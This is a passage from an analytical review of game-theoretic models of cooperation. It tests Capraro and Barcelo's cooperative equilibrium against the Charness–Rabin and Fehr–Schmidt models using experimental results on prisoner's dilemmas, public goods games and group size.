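Barcelo and Capraro also apply the procedure to Bertrand competition, in which N firms each name a price, the firm with the lowest price makes the only sale, and firms tied for the lowest price share it. Suppose the highest possible price is 100. If two firms both charge it, each earns 50. A firm would gain 49 by undercutting to 99 and could lose its 50, so τ is nearly one half. The predicted price is about 50 with two firms and 11 with three. With four firms it falls to the lowest price allowed, if that price is at least 2.

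### The leaving probability and the group weight

The cooperative equilibrium's leaving probability, c/b, is also the smallest group weight at which a player cooperates in the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model.

This follows from the symmetry of the games. In the Charness–Rabin model, b is what one person's cooperation gives to everyone else. In the cooperative equilibrium, the possible gain and loss from leaving add up to what one person gets from everyone else's cooperation. These two amounts are equal when all players are in the same position. The two fractions can differ in games where the effects of cooperation don't simply add up. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 5, τ is 4/11, but claiming 300 when the other player also claims 300 requires a group weight of 2/3, because the player gives up 4 to save the other player 6.

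A low c/b thus favours cooperation in the Charness–Rabin model because helping others costs little relative to what they gain, and in the cooperative equilibrium because others will probably cooperate too.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative equilibrium and the Charness–Rabin model can make identical predictions. The cooperative equilibrium gives a cooperation rate of 1 − τ/(1 − τ). The Charness–Rabin model gives the same rate if, for every value w up to one half, the share of people with a group weight below w is w/(1 − w). Half of the population would then have a weight below one third, and nobody would have a weight above one half. Barcelo and Capraro ask whether a utility function could express the cooperative equilibrium. The Charness–Rabin function does so for this game if the weights are distributed in this way.

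For larger groups, no fixed distribution of weights on the total payoff can reproduce the cooperative equilibrium's predictions. When τ is one third, the equilibrium predicts 50 percent cooperation between two players and none among four, although cooperation requires the same weight on the group's total in both cases. The predictions differ because the cooperative equilibrium also requires all N − 1 other players to keep cooperating.

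### What happens when one person leaves

That requirement comes from how Barcelo and Capraro calculate a contributor's payoff when someone else keeps their money. In their forty-person game, a contributor who gives all 10 cents gets $2.00 if everyone else does the same, $1.95 if one other person keeps their money, and 5 cents if all the others do. The forecast uses the 5-cent payoff whenever anyone else keeps their money, even if only one person does.

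A less gloomy player would subtract only what each departure costs. On average a share τ of the others leave, so someone who cooperates expects b(1 − τ) − c, which again comes to b − 2c. The predicted rate is then (b − 2c)/(b − c) for a group of any size. For the games that Barcelo and Capraro ran, with a marginal return of 0.5 and a benefit three times the cost, the two ways of valuing departures give:

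| Game | Players | τ | Chance that all others stay | Predicted cooperation | Prediction if each departure costs one contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0.33 | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Public goods game | 40 | 0.026 | 36% | 35% | 97% |
| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0.33 | 2% | 0% | 50% |

In the last column, group size affects cooperation just as it does in the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model. The prediction that cooperation collapses in a large prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on treating a single defection as a complete breakdown of cooperation. This assumption is understandable, since people may fear that one defector will be followed by many, but in a one-shot game the players choose simultaneously, so no one can defect in response to someone else.

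The assumption that people leave independently matters just as much. Capraro considers it natural when players are anonymous and can't communicate, and adds that cases where one player influences another would be more interesting. But even without communication, people can expect others to act alike because they all face the same choice. Suppose players thought the others would either all leave, with probability τ, or all stay. Then, whatever the group size, the chance that they all stay would be 1 − τ, and the prediction for the N-person prisoner's dilemma would again be (b − 2c)/(b − c). So the collapse requires assuming both that people expect others to decide independently and that they count one departure as the loss of everyone.

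Barcelo and Capraro's general definition also contains a mistake. It gives the probability that only a particular set of people leaves as τ raised to the power of the number of people in the set. This is actually the probability that at least those people leave, so the definition counts some cases more than once. With four players and a τ of one third, the probabilities add up to 1.67 instead of 1. The problem doesn't arise with two players. The theorems are unaffected, because their proofs need only the probability that nobody leaves and the probability that somebody does, which add up to 1.

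### How much depends on the formula for τ

Capraro has no theory of why people should estimate the chance of defection as the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, and he admits that other formulas are possible. In the working paper, he also says that a different formula for the whole forecast may turn out to be better.

The choice of τ greatly affects the prediction. For a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit three times the cost, the steps above give a cooperation rate of 1 − 1.5τ. Capraro's formula sets τ at 1/3, which gives the 50 percent. But the working paper notes that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If players gave double weight to the possible loss from leaving, τ would be 1/5 and predicted cooperation would be 70 percent. The idea of forecasting by coalitions gives no reason to prefer either value.

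Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, extend the model to bargaining games and prefer to treat the leaving probability as a parameter rather than fix it with the 2013 formula. They require only that it be zero when nobody could gain by leaving, and less than one when leaving might end in a loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, the probability can then take any value below one, so the model can predict any rate of cooperation from none to full. They still use the 2013 formula when they need a number to compare with an experiment. The model therefore has no free parameters only when it includes that formula.

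The version for N players also covers few games. Barcelo and Capraro restrict it to what they call highly symmetric games. In these games, all players have the same options and interchangeable positions, and there is one Nash equilibrium and one outcome with the highest total payoff, with everyone doing the same thing in each. This excludes groups in which some members are richer than others or benefit more from the public good. It also excludes the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's sacrifice is enough for everybody. When a game has several equilibria, it isn't clear which one to use as the reference point for working out what a player gains or loses by leaving.

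### In what sense the model is utilitarian

Capraro and Barcelo class both the cooperative equilibrium and the Charness–Rabin model as utilitarian, but players in the cooperative equilibrium put no weight on anyone else's payoff. In the worked example, the forecast of 10 cents is one player's own expected earnings. In the working paper, Capraro calls the tendency to cooperate "nothing more than a deeper and smarter realization of selfishness". Capraro and Halpern also list the cooperative equilibrium separately from models in which people care about others.

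When players form the joint plan, the coalition aims for the outcome with the highest total payoff. The restriction also depends on other people's payoffs, because it rules out any outcome that leaves anyone below the forecast. The model is therefore utilitarian about what players consider doing together, but not about what each of them wants. The extended version isn't utilitarian even in this weaker sense, because it requires the joint plan to divide the payoff fairly. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 10 if both cooperate, but pays 20 to the defector and 1 to the cooperator if only one does. The joint plan is still mutual cooperation, although its total of 20 is lower than the 21 they would get if only one cooperated.

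The difference from a real concern for others shows up when the other person has no decision to make. Charness and Rabin's choosers gave up money to enrich strangers who couldn't cooperate in return. A chooser who followed only the best forecast of their own earnings would have kept the money. To account for such giving, Capraro's working paper adds a separate altruism function, but he defines it as whatever people give in these choices, so it describes the giving without predicting it.

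Barcelo and Capraro nevertheless attribute both of the model's group-size predictions to a single cause, a "tendency to maximise total welfare". This fits the public goods game, where a larger group has more to gain from full cooperation. But in the N-person prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is worth b − c to each player whatever the group size, so the total payoff also grows with every added member, yet the model predicts less cooperation. Predicted cooperation falls as the group grows because players become less confident that everyone else will cooperate, and each fears being left to pay the cost alone.

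## Do the models predict how cooperation changes with its costs and benefits?

With two players, both models tie cooperation to what it costs compared with what it brings the other player. If the cost falls or the benefit grows, more people should cooperate. Capraro compared the cooperative equilibrium with experiments that other researchers had already published:

| Game | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
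| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 20, R = 15, P = 5, S = 0 | 50% cooperate | 58% and 65%, under two descriptions of the game |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 10, R = 7, P = 3, S = 0 | 25% cooperate | 37% in the laboratory, 47% online |
| Traveler's Dilemma, claims 180 to 300, penalty 5 | claims of 296 or 297 | average claim 280 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, claims 180 to 300, penalty 180 | claims of 180 | about 80% claim 180, average 201 |
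| Traveler's Dilemma, claims 2 to 100, penalty 2 | claims of about 99 | 28 of 45 game theorists claim 97 or more |
| Two-person public goods game, γ = 0.8 | 67% of the endowment | 50% of the endowment |

The two averages for claims from 180 to 300 come from Goeree and Holt's own paper, and the other results are as Capraro reports them.

Capraro calls his predictions "satisfactorily accurate", and in the Traveler's Dilemma they are fairly close. In the other games, the model predicted too little cooperation in the two prisoner's dilemmas and too much in the public goods game, where the benefit of cooperating is largest relative to its cost. The benefit is three times the cost in the first prisoner's dilemma and about 2.3 times in the second. The public goods game amounts to a prisoner's dilemma with a ratio of four, because each cent contributed costs the giver 0.2 cents and brings the other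 player 0.8. As the ratio rises from 2.3 to 3 to 4, predicted cooperation rises from 25 to 50 to 67 percent, but actual cooperation rose from about 40 percent to about 60 and then fell to 50. These were different experiments with different people, so the comparison is rough.

Capraro also chose these comparisons after the results existed, so experiments run after 2013 are a harder test.

### Raising the benefit

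Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, varied only the benefit of cooperation. They gave 308 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 10 cents each and let them transfer any amount of it to a partner. They multiplied each transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, which is the ratio of benefit to cost. Each person faced only one multiplier, and between 56 and 66 people faced each.

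For each step of one in the multiplier, the average share given rose by about 2.4 percentage points. Since people gave roughly 65 percent overall, the regression line implies these approximate averages:

| Benefit divided by cost | Group weight needed | Cooperative equilibrium | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 75% | 65% |
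| 10 | 0.10 | 89% | 77% |

Both models correctly predict the direction of the change. From a ratio of 3 upwards, the cooperative equilibrium's predictions are within about 12 points of the average. But at a ratio of 2 it predicts that nobody gives anything, whereas people gave more than half of their money.

Capraro might reply that the leaving probability is an average, and that some people would trust the joint plan even when the typical person did not. At a ratio of 2, a player with leaving probability τ cooperates at a rate of 1 − 2τ, or not at all if that is negative. If τ were one third for half the players and two thirds for the rest, the average would still be one half, but overall cooperation would be 17 percent instead of zero. Differences between people therefore raise predicted cooperation, but not enough to correct the prediction. Even if half the players were certain that the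 other would stay and half were certain that the other would leave, cooperation would reach only 50 percent. The model would also need a new parameter for how much people differ.

The one-parameter Charness–Rabin model can fit the last column of the table if 58 percent of people have a group weight of at least 0.5 and another 19 percent have one between 0.1 and 0.5. These weights are much higher than those measured when people simply divide money. Bruhin and colleagues' estimates imply that at ratios from 2 to 5 only the strong altruists, about 40 percent of their students, would cooperate. At a ratio of 10 the moderate altruists would join them if they expected cooperation, raising the total to up to 90 percent. Cooperation should therefore stay level and then jump. Variation within each type would smooth the jump, but it wouldn't easily explain why people gave so much at a ratio of 2.

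The distribution of gifts partly fits the Charness–Rabin model. Over half of the participants gave everything and 22 percent gave nothing, and larger multipliers moved people from giving nothing to giving everything, as the model's threshold implies. But 19 percent gave exactly half, and this share didn't change detectably with the multiplier. When Capraro and colleagues asked the half-givers why, 24 percent said that giving half was fair, although it doesn't generally equalise payoffs in this game. Another 22 percent said they were hedging because they didn't know what their partner would do.

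Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, raised the reward for mutual cooperation instead. Their 348 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made a single choice. Two cooperators earned $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session, while a lone defector earned $7, a lone cooperator $1 and two defectors $2 each.

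| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperative equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0% | 23% |
| $4 | 5% | 34% |
| $5 | 39% | 51% |
| $6 | 75% | 60% |

Only the last two games are strictly social dilemmas, because when the reward is $3 or $4, two cooperators earn no more in total than a cooperator and a defector. With mutual cooperation as the joint plan in all four games, the cooperative equilibrium's predictions are off by 20 points on average. It predicts that cooperation rises by 75 points from the first game to the last, about twice the actual rise.

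A much simpler formula predicts cooperation better. In 1967 Anatol Rapoport proposed measuring how favourable a prisoner's dilemma is to cooperation by (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the range of possible payoffs. Read as a cooperation rate, this index gives 17, 33, 50 and 67 percent for the four games, which differ from the observed rates by less than 4 percentage points on average. For each of the five multipliers in the earlier experiment, it is at least as close as the cooperative equilibrium. Like the cooperative equilibrium, Rapoport's index has no free parameters, but it involves no coalitions or forecasts. The cooperative equilibrium's moderate success in these games is therefore weak evidence that people reason in the way Capraro describes.

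After participants had chosen, Charness and colleagues asked them how many others they thought had cooperated. Their answers are evidence against a pure concern for the total. With a reward of $5, cooperating with a cooperator costs $2 and brings the other player $4, which requires a group weight of 0.5. Cooperating with a defector costs $1 and brings the other player $5, which requires a weight of only 0.2. Someone with a weight of 0.3 should therefore cooperate only if they expect the other player to defect. But the cooperators in this game expected 65 percent of people to cooperate, while the defectors expected 30 percent.

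People may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices, which would exaggerate this gap. If the gap is real, the full Charness–Rabin function can account for it, provided that more than half of players' concern for the group is for the lowest payoff. Players then need less concern for the group to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation makes cooperation more valuable and defecting against a cooperator less tempting. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used eight games to separate such effects. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points, and the other payoffs varied so that the temptation to defect, the risk of cooperating and the gain from mutual cooperation, each measured as a percentage, changed independently.

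At the University of Nottingham, 162 students took part in an experiment in which each person played all eight games without learning any results in between. In a second experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. Capraro's procedure gives the predictions in the fourth column:

| T | P | S | Cooperative equilibrium | Students, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
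| 600 | 200 | 90 | 67% | 49% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 66% | 45% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 21% | 36% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 15% | 38% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0% | 38% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0% | 28% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0% | 28% | 53% |

The cooperative equilibrium correctly predicts which two games have the most cooperation in both groups, but its predicted levels of cooperation are far off. In the four games where it predicts no cooperation, about a third of the students and half of the online workers cooperated. Its average error is 25 percentage points for the students and 36 for the online workers. Guessing 50 percent for every game would have given average errors of 13 and 6 points, but it could not have predicted which games produce more cooperation. Rapoport's index does better than the cooperative equilibrium here too, but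 its average error is still 10 points for the students and 23 for the online workers.

Much of the error comes from the effect of temptation, the payoff to a lone defector. When mutual defection pays 200, raising temptation from 600 to 800 should cut cooperation by 46 to 51 points, because it doubles the leaving probability from one quarter to one half. In the two pairs of games that test this, cooperation fell by 13 and 7 points among the students and by 2 and 11 points among the online workers. Gächter and colleagues found no significant overall effect of temptation in the experiment with those online workers. They did find one among the students and among a separate group of online workers, both of whom played all eight games. People may notice temptation mainly when they can compare one game with another.

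A larger gain from mutual cooperation, by contrast, increased cooperation in both experiments. This agrees with earlier work that Gächter and colleagues review. In one experiment, participants played 11 prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff for mutual defection, and they cooperated less as that payoff rose. Both models predict this, but a higher payoff for mutual defection both reduces the gain from mutual cooperation and increases what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, so that experiment alone couldn't separate the two effects.

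Fixed group weights also don't explain the students' choices in the eight games well. For a player who expects the other to cooperate, the weight required to cooperate ranges from 0.21 in the second game to 0.94 in the seventh. If every student had a fixed weight and expected cooperation, only those with a weight between these two values would change their choice between games. The students' cooperation rates differed by at most 21 percentage points between games, so about a fifth of them should have switched, but 67 percent did. Some of them may have expected different behaviour in different games, but many may have chosen inconsistently.

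### How much could mistakes explain?

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed, builds inconsistency into the model. Its players make random errors, though costly ones less often, and they allow for other players' errors too. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always costs c compared with defecting, so in the most common version of the model

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(s·c)).

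The parameter s measures how sensitive players are to differences in payoff. If s is zero, they ignore payoffs and choose at random, cooperating half the time. As s increases, they cooperate less, so the model cannot produce a cooperation rate above 50 percent.

The formula doesn't include b, the benefit one player's cooperation brings to the other, because a selfish player has no reason to care about it. If people gave only by mistake, they would therefore have given the same amount whether the experimenters doubled their gifts or multiplied them by ten. But they gave more when the multiplier was larger, and on average they gave more than half.

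Adding a group weight to the model solves both problems:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(s(c − wb))).

A player now cooperates more than half the time when w is greater than c/b. The threshold is the same as in the Charness–Rabin model, but players with w close to it will sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. They would switch between the two in similar games, as many of the Nottingham students did, and their cooperation would rise gradually with the benefit.

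Mistakes are harder to rule out in the public goods game, because raising the marginal return, γ, both increases the benefit to others and lowers the cost of contributing. In a two-person game, increasing γ from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the other player's gain from each contributed cent from 0.6 to 0.8 cents, and halves the contributor's net cost from 0.4 to 0.2 cents. Contributions might rise because people want to help, or because contributing by mistake has become cheaper.

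In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) separated these explanations by giving each contribution an internal return, which goes to the contributor, and a different external return, which goes to each other player. Raising only the external return makes a contribution more useful to others at the same cost to the contributor. Participants played ten such games without learning any results between games. Contributions generally rose with the external return, which selfish players who made mistakes would have had no reason to consider.

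This result is evidence that mistakes are not the only cause of contributions, but they may still account for a large part of them. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) reported an earlier experiment and attributed contributions above the selfish prediction to random variation in behaviour and a few altruistic players.

Varying the external return doesn't help us choose between the two utilitarian models. In a two-person game with internal return m and external return e, the required group weight and the leaving probability are again equal, both being (1 − m)/e, so a higher external return encourages contributions in both models.

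Mistakes are a more convincing explanation in the Traveler's Dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. When the penalty is 5, claiming too much costs little. If some travellers claim too much, a selfish traveller's best reply is also higher, which encourages still higher claims. A large penalty makes mistakes costly and stops this process.

A group weight also predicts the right direction of change here, but it explains the high claims only if people are implausibly generous. With a penalty of q, matching a claim of 300 requires a weight of at least (q − 1)/(q + 1), which is 0.67 for a penalty of 5 and 0.99 for a penalty of 180. Nearly 80 percent of Goeree and Holt's students claimed 300 with the small penalty, and they are unlikely to have all had a weight of at least 0.67 when Charness and Rabin's fitted weight was only about 0.27.

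### Repeated games

*Cooperative equilibria in iterated social dilemmas* (Capraro, Venanzi and colleagues, 2013) extended the cooperative equilibrium to repeated games. This version doesn't calculate the leaving probability from the payoffs. Instead, every player assumes in the first round that there is an even chance the others will keep to the joint plan. If a player has seen k cooperative choices by round t, the estimated chance becomes (k + 1)/(t + 1). From the second round on, the forecast also uses the average of what others have done.

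They compared this version with a model of selfish players who learn from experience and make mistakes. In a ten-round Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 5 and claims from 80 to 200, the cooperative equilibrium's predictions differed from the average claim by 4.0 per round, and the learning model's by 9.2.

This is a good result, but knowing the earlier rounds makes prediction much easier. In rounds two to ten, predicting that each round's average would equal the previous one gave an error of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the cooperative equilibrium. The cooperative equilibrium did better than this rule with penalties of 50 and 80, where claims fell sharply over time. In a 25-round prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing partners, the cooperative equilibrium's predictions of the defection rate were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

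Models fitted to data can also predict repeated games well. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, collected 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They predicted the choices in each version using a statistical model fitted to the other 29. The model predicted 86 percent of individual choices correctly. It used both players' previous choices as well as the payoffs, so this figure doesn't show how well the payoffs alone predict choices.

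The first round is a better test of that, because players have no history to go on. Capraro and colleagues used data from a public goods game in which groups of four changed members every round. The repeated version of the cooperative equilibrium and the original one-shot formula give these predictions for the first round:

| Marginal return | Repeated version | One-shot formula | Average contribution |
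|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 67% | 65% |

Contributions rose with the marginal return, as both utilitarian models predict. The one-shot formula is almost exactly right for the highest return, but it predicts no contributions at the two lower returns, where people gave about half of their money. The repeated version predicts too little at all three returns, and Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes accurate only after a few rounds of play.

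## Do the models predict how cooperation changes with the size of the group?

Those experiments all varied the payoffs and kept the group size fixed. Barcelo and Capraro instead varied the group size, with an old disagreement about its effect in mind. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to fail because, as a group grows, each member's gain from cooperating shrinks relative to the cost. Later writers replied that in some situations the gain doesn't shrink and may even grow.

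Group size affects incentives differently in the two standard games for many players. In a larger group, full cooperation is worth more to each player in the public goods game but not in the N-person prisoner's dilemma, where more people have to cooperate to produce the same benefit. Barcelo and Capraro therefore expected larger groups to cooperate more in the public goods game and less in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier experiments had not settled the question because most used repeated games, and the one-shot experiments on the prisoner's dilemma had changed the cost or the benefit along with the group size.

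### Two experiments with online workers

Barcelo and Capraro paid American participants 30 cents each for taking part and randomly assigned each to one of four games. Two were the four-person public goods game and the two-person prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The other two were versions of these games with larger groups but the same endowment, marginal return, cost and benefit.

They chose the group sizes with the cooperative equilibrium in mind. Because it predicts that cooperation rises slowly with group size in the public goods game, they compared groups of four and forty. In the prisoner's dilemma it predicts a steep fall, so they started with pairs, in case cooperation in groups of three or more was already too rare to fall further. They chose eleven for the larger group because 30 cents divides evenly among ten people. These choices were sensible, but they mean the model was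 tested where it predicts large changes.

| Game | Players in group | Participants | Gave nothing | Gave everything | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 62 | 48% | 31% | 3.92 cents |
| Public goods game | 40 | 66 | 21% | 61% | 6.91 cents |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 74% | 26% | – |

Both changes went in the expected direction. In the public goods game the average contribution rose by 3 cents, and a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in ten thousand experiments. Almost all the rise came from people giving everything instead of nothing. The share who gave only part of their money hardly changed, from 21 percent in groups of four to 18 percent in groups of forty.

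The difference in the share of women between the small and large groups can't explain the result. Women made up 31 percent of the players in the groups of four and 51 percent in the groups of forty, perhaps by chance or because Barcelo and Capraro excluded anyone who failed their questions about the rules. Even if every woman had given all 10 cents and every man nothing, a difference of 20 percentage points would have raised the average by only 2 cents.

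The fall in the prisoner's dilemma is much less certain. In the pairs, 31 of 75 people cooperated, compared with 20 of 78 in the groups of eleven. The reported p-value of 0.04 is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it would have been about 0.06 if one fewer person in the pairs had cooperated. The true fall could plausibly be anything from 1 to 30 percentage points.

### A rival model: dislike of inequality

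Barcelo and Capraro compared four models with these results. One of them is not utilitarian. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people care about their own payoff and dislike inequality, especially when they are behind. Player i's utility is

U_i = π_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(π_j − π_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(π_i − π_j, 0), with 0 ≤ β ≤ α.

Both sums run over the other N − 1 players. The weight α multiplies the average amount by which others are ahead of the player, and β multiplies the average amount by which the player is ahead of them. The formula does not include the group's total payoff.

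Suppose that everyone else in a public goods game gives everything. A player who keeps one unit gains 1 − γ. All the players lose the same return on that unit, including the one who kept it, so the keeper ends up exactly one unit ahead of each of the others. A lead of one unit costs β in utility, so the player gives when

β ≥ 1 − γ.

Group size doesn't appear in this condition. With a marginal return of 0.5, a player needs a β of at least 0.5 in a group of four and in a group of forty. (Capraro and Halpern print the threshold as (1 − γ)/γ, because they mistakenly multiply the lead by the marginal return, but their version doesn't depend on group size either.)

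In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while everyone else cooperates saves c. Each of the others also loses a share of the benefit, b/(N − 1). The defector is therefore ahead of each of them by c + b/(N − 1), and cooperates instead only when

β ≥ c / (c + b/(N − 1)).

As the group grows, the benefit is spread over more people, so defecting gives a player a smaller lead over each of them. With a benefit three times the cost, the threshold rises from 0.25 in pairs to 0.77 in groups of eleven. Barcelo and Capraro's printed proof also divides the cost by N − 1, which makes the threshold rise even faster.

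The Fehr–Schmidt model thus correctly predicts less cooperation in a larger prisoner's dilemma, but it predicts no change in the public goods game. It could predict a change there only if people expected others to be more generous in larger groups, and the model does not explain why they would.

Accounting for players' expectations also makes it harder for the model to explain how much people cooperated. If a player expects a share p of the others to cooperate and the rest to defect, βp − α(1 − p) replaces β in both conditions. Since α is at least as large as β, this expression is never positive when p is one half or less, so anyone who expects no more than half of the others to cooperate should defect. Fewer than half of the players cooperated in each prisoner's dilemma, so the model can explain the choices of those who did only if they overestimated how many others would cooperate.

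### Which models get both directions right?

The one-parameter Charness–Rabin model has the opposite problem. As the group grows, the model's threshold for the group weight falls from 0.33 to 0.026 in the public goods game, which fits the rise in contributions. In the prisoner's dilemma the threshold stays at 0.33, so the model predicts no change in cooperation.

The full Charness–Rabin function also includes concern for the lowest payoff, which δ measures. Barcelo and Capraro report that it gets both directions right and leave "the tedious computation to the reader". If at least one other player cooperates fully, the thresholds are:

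- in the public goods game, w ≥ (1 − γ) / [(1 − δ)γ(N − 1) + δ];
- in the N-person prisoner's dilemma, w ≥ c / [(1 − δ)b + δ(c + b/(N − 1))].

When δ is 0, these are the thresholds of the one-parameter model. When δ is 1, they are the Fehr–Schmidt thresholds, with w in place of β. Concern for the total payoff therefore makes cooperation rise with group size in the public goods game, and concern for the worst-off player makes it fall with group size in the prisoner's dilemma.

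A lower threshold in this table means that more people should cooperate. The last row gives predicted cooperation itself.

| Model | Public goods game, 4 → 40 players | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 → 11 players | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt, β needed | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.77 | 2 |
| One-parameter Charness–Rabin, w needed | 0.33 → 0.026 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 1 |
| Full Charness–Rabin with δ = 0.5, w needed | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.29 → 0.47 | 2 |
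| Cooperative equilibrium, predicted cooperation | 0% → 35% | 50% → 0% | 0 |

The full model's success in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what players expect. In a pair, the other player may well defect, leaving a cooperator worst off. In a group of eleven, at least one of the ten others will almost certainly cooperate. With a benefit three times the cost, the model predicts less cooperation in the larger group only if players think that each other person has at least a 32 percent chance of cooperating. If they think the chance is lower, it predicts more cooperation in the larger group. When their expectations match the cooperation rates in the experiment, the threshold for cooperating rises only from 0.43 to 0.47, a small change compared with the fall in cooperation from 41 to 26 percent.

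Another one-parameter model, which Barcelo and Capraro didn't consider, also gets both directions right. It puts a weight on the group's average payoff instead of its total. However, it can't match all the cooperation rates. Cooperating requires almost the same weight in pairs as in groups of forty, so the model predicts similar rates in both, but 41 percent cooperated fully in the pairs and 61 percent in the groups of forty.

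Guessing at random between a rise, a fall and no change would give the right answer for both games one time in nine. Barcelo and Capraro also predicted both directions from a simple argument about payoffs, before applying any model. So the two successes support the cooperative equilibrium, but not very strongly.

The Fehr–Schmidt model's failure is more serious than that of the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model, because the rise in cooperation it fails to predict in the public goods game is better established than the fall that Charness–Rabin fails to predict in the prisoner's dilemma. The Charness–Rabin model requires the same group weight, one third, in the group of four and in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where the shares who cooperated fully were 31, 41 and 26 percent respectively. With samples of this size, we can't clearly distinguish these shares from a single rate of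 about a third. If the true rates were equal, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time.

### How far off the levels are

Because the cooperative equilibrium has no free parameters, Barcelo and Capraro could compare its predicted levels directly with the results:

| Game | Players | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0 cents | 3.92 cents |
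| Public goods game | 40 | 3.46 cents | 6.91 cents |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0% | 26% |

They write that the predictions are "not dramatically far" from the data, but still "quite off" in at least three of the four cases. "Quite off" is the fairer description, because predicting that nobody will contribute when half of the players contribute something is a large error.

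In the public goods game, the model predicts the size of the change well. Contributions rose by 30 percent of the endowment and the model predicts a rise of 35 percent, though its predicted contributions are far too low in both the smallest and the largest groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that cooperation falls by 50 percentage points, about three times the actual fall.

The steep fall follows from the requirement that everyone else keep to the joint plan. With a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, the leaving probability is one third whatever the group size, and the forecasts are:

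| Players | Chance that all others stay | Forecast for keeping to the joint plan | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10 cents | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 3.3 cents | 17% |
| 4 | 30% | −1.1 cents | 0% |
| 11 | 2% | −9.5 cents | 0% |

With four or more players, the forecast payoff from keeping to the joint plan is lower than that from mutual defection, which earns nothing, so the model predicts no cooperation. Barcelo and Capraro found cooperation in groups of eleven when the benefit was three times the cost, but the benefit would have to be about ten times the cost for the model to predict it.

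The Charness–Rabin model needs weights from elsewhere to predict levels of cooperation. The weights that Bruhin and colleagues estimated imply that nine in ten people should give everything in the group of forty, but only 61 percent did. Multiplying a person's concern for one stranger by thirty-nine therefore seems a poor way to predict how much they will give up for thirty-nine strangers.

### Would an error term help?

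Barcelo and Capraro suggest that many players in a one-shot game make mistakes when they work out what to do. They propose a "quantal cooperative equilibrium", modelled on quantal response equilibrium, with one parameter for how often players miscalculate the cooperative equilibrium. They don't develop the idea, and the new model would lose the cooperative equilibrium's advantage of having no free parameters.

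In its simplest form, some players would follow the cooperative equilibrium and the rest would choose at random, giving half on average. The prediction for pairs would stay at 50 percent. About half of the players would have to choose at random to match the 26 percent in groups of eleven, and nearly 80 percent to match the contributions in the group of four. No amount of random choice could match the group of forty, where the model predicts 35 percent and people gave 69 percent, because random choices can only move the prediction towards 50 percent.

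A different kind of mistake could raise predicted contributions further. For example, if players underestimated the chance that others would leave, their forecasts for the joint plan would be higher. But this would shift the forecasts systematically, and a theory would have to explain why people err in that direction.

### Size alone, or size together with the benefit?

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size on cooperation is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when the extra members raise the benefit of cooperating or lower its cost. In their public goods game, the reward for full cooperation rose with group size. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the negative effect comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where the p-value was 0.04.

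Group size also changed how much each recipient gained. A cooperator in a pair gave 30 cents to one person, while a cooperator in a group of eleven gave 3 cents to each of ten people. People may find it less worthwhile to help when nobody gains much, even if they don't worry about how many others will cooperate, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

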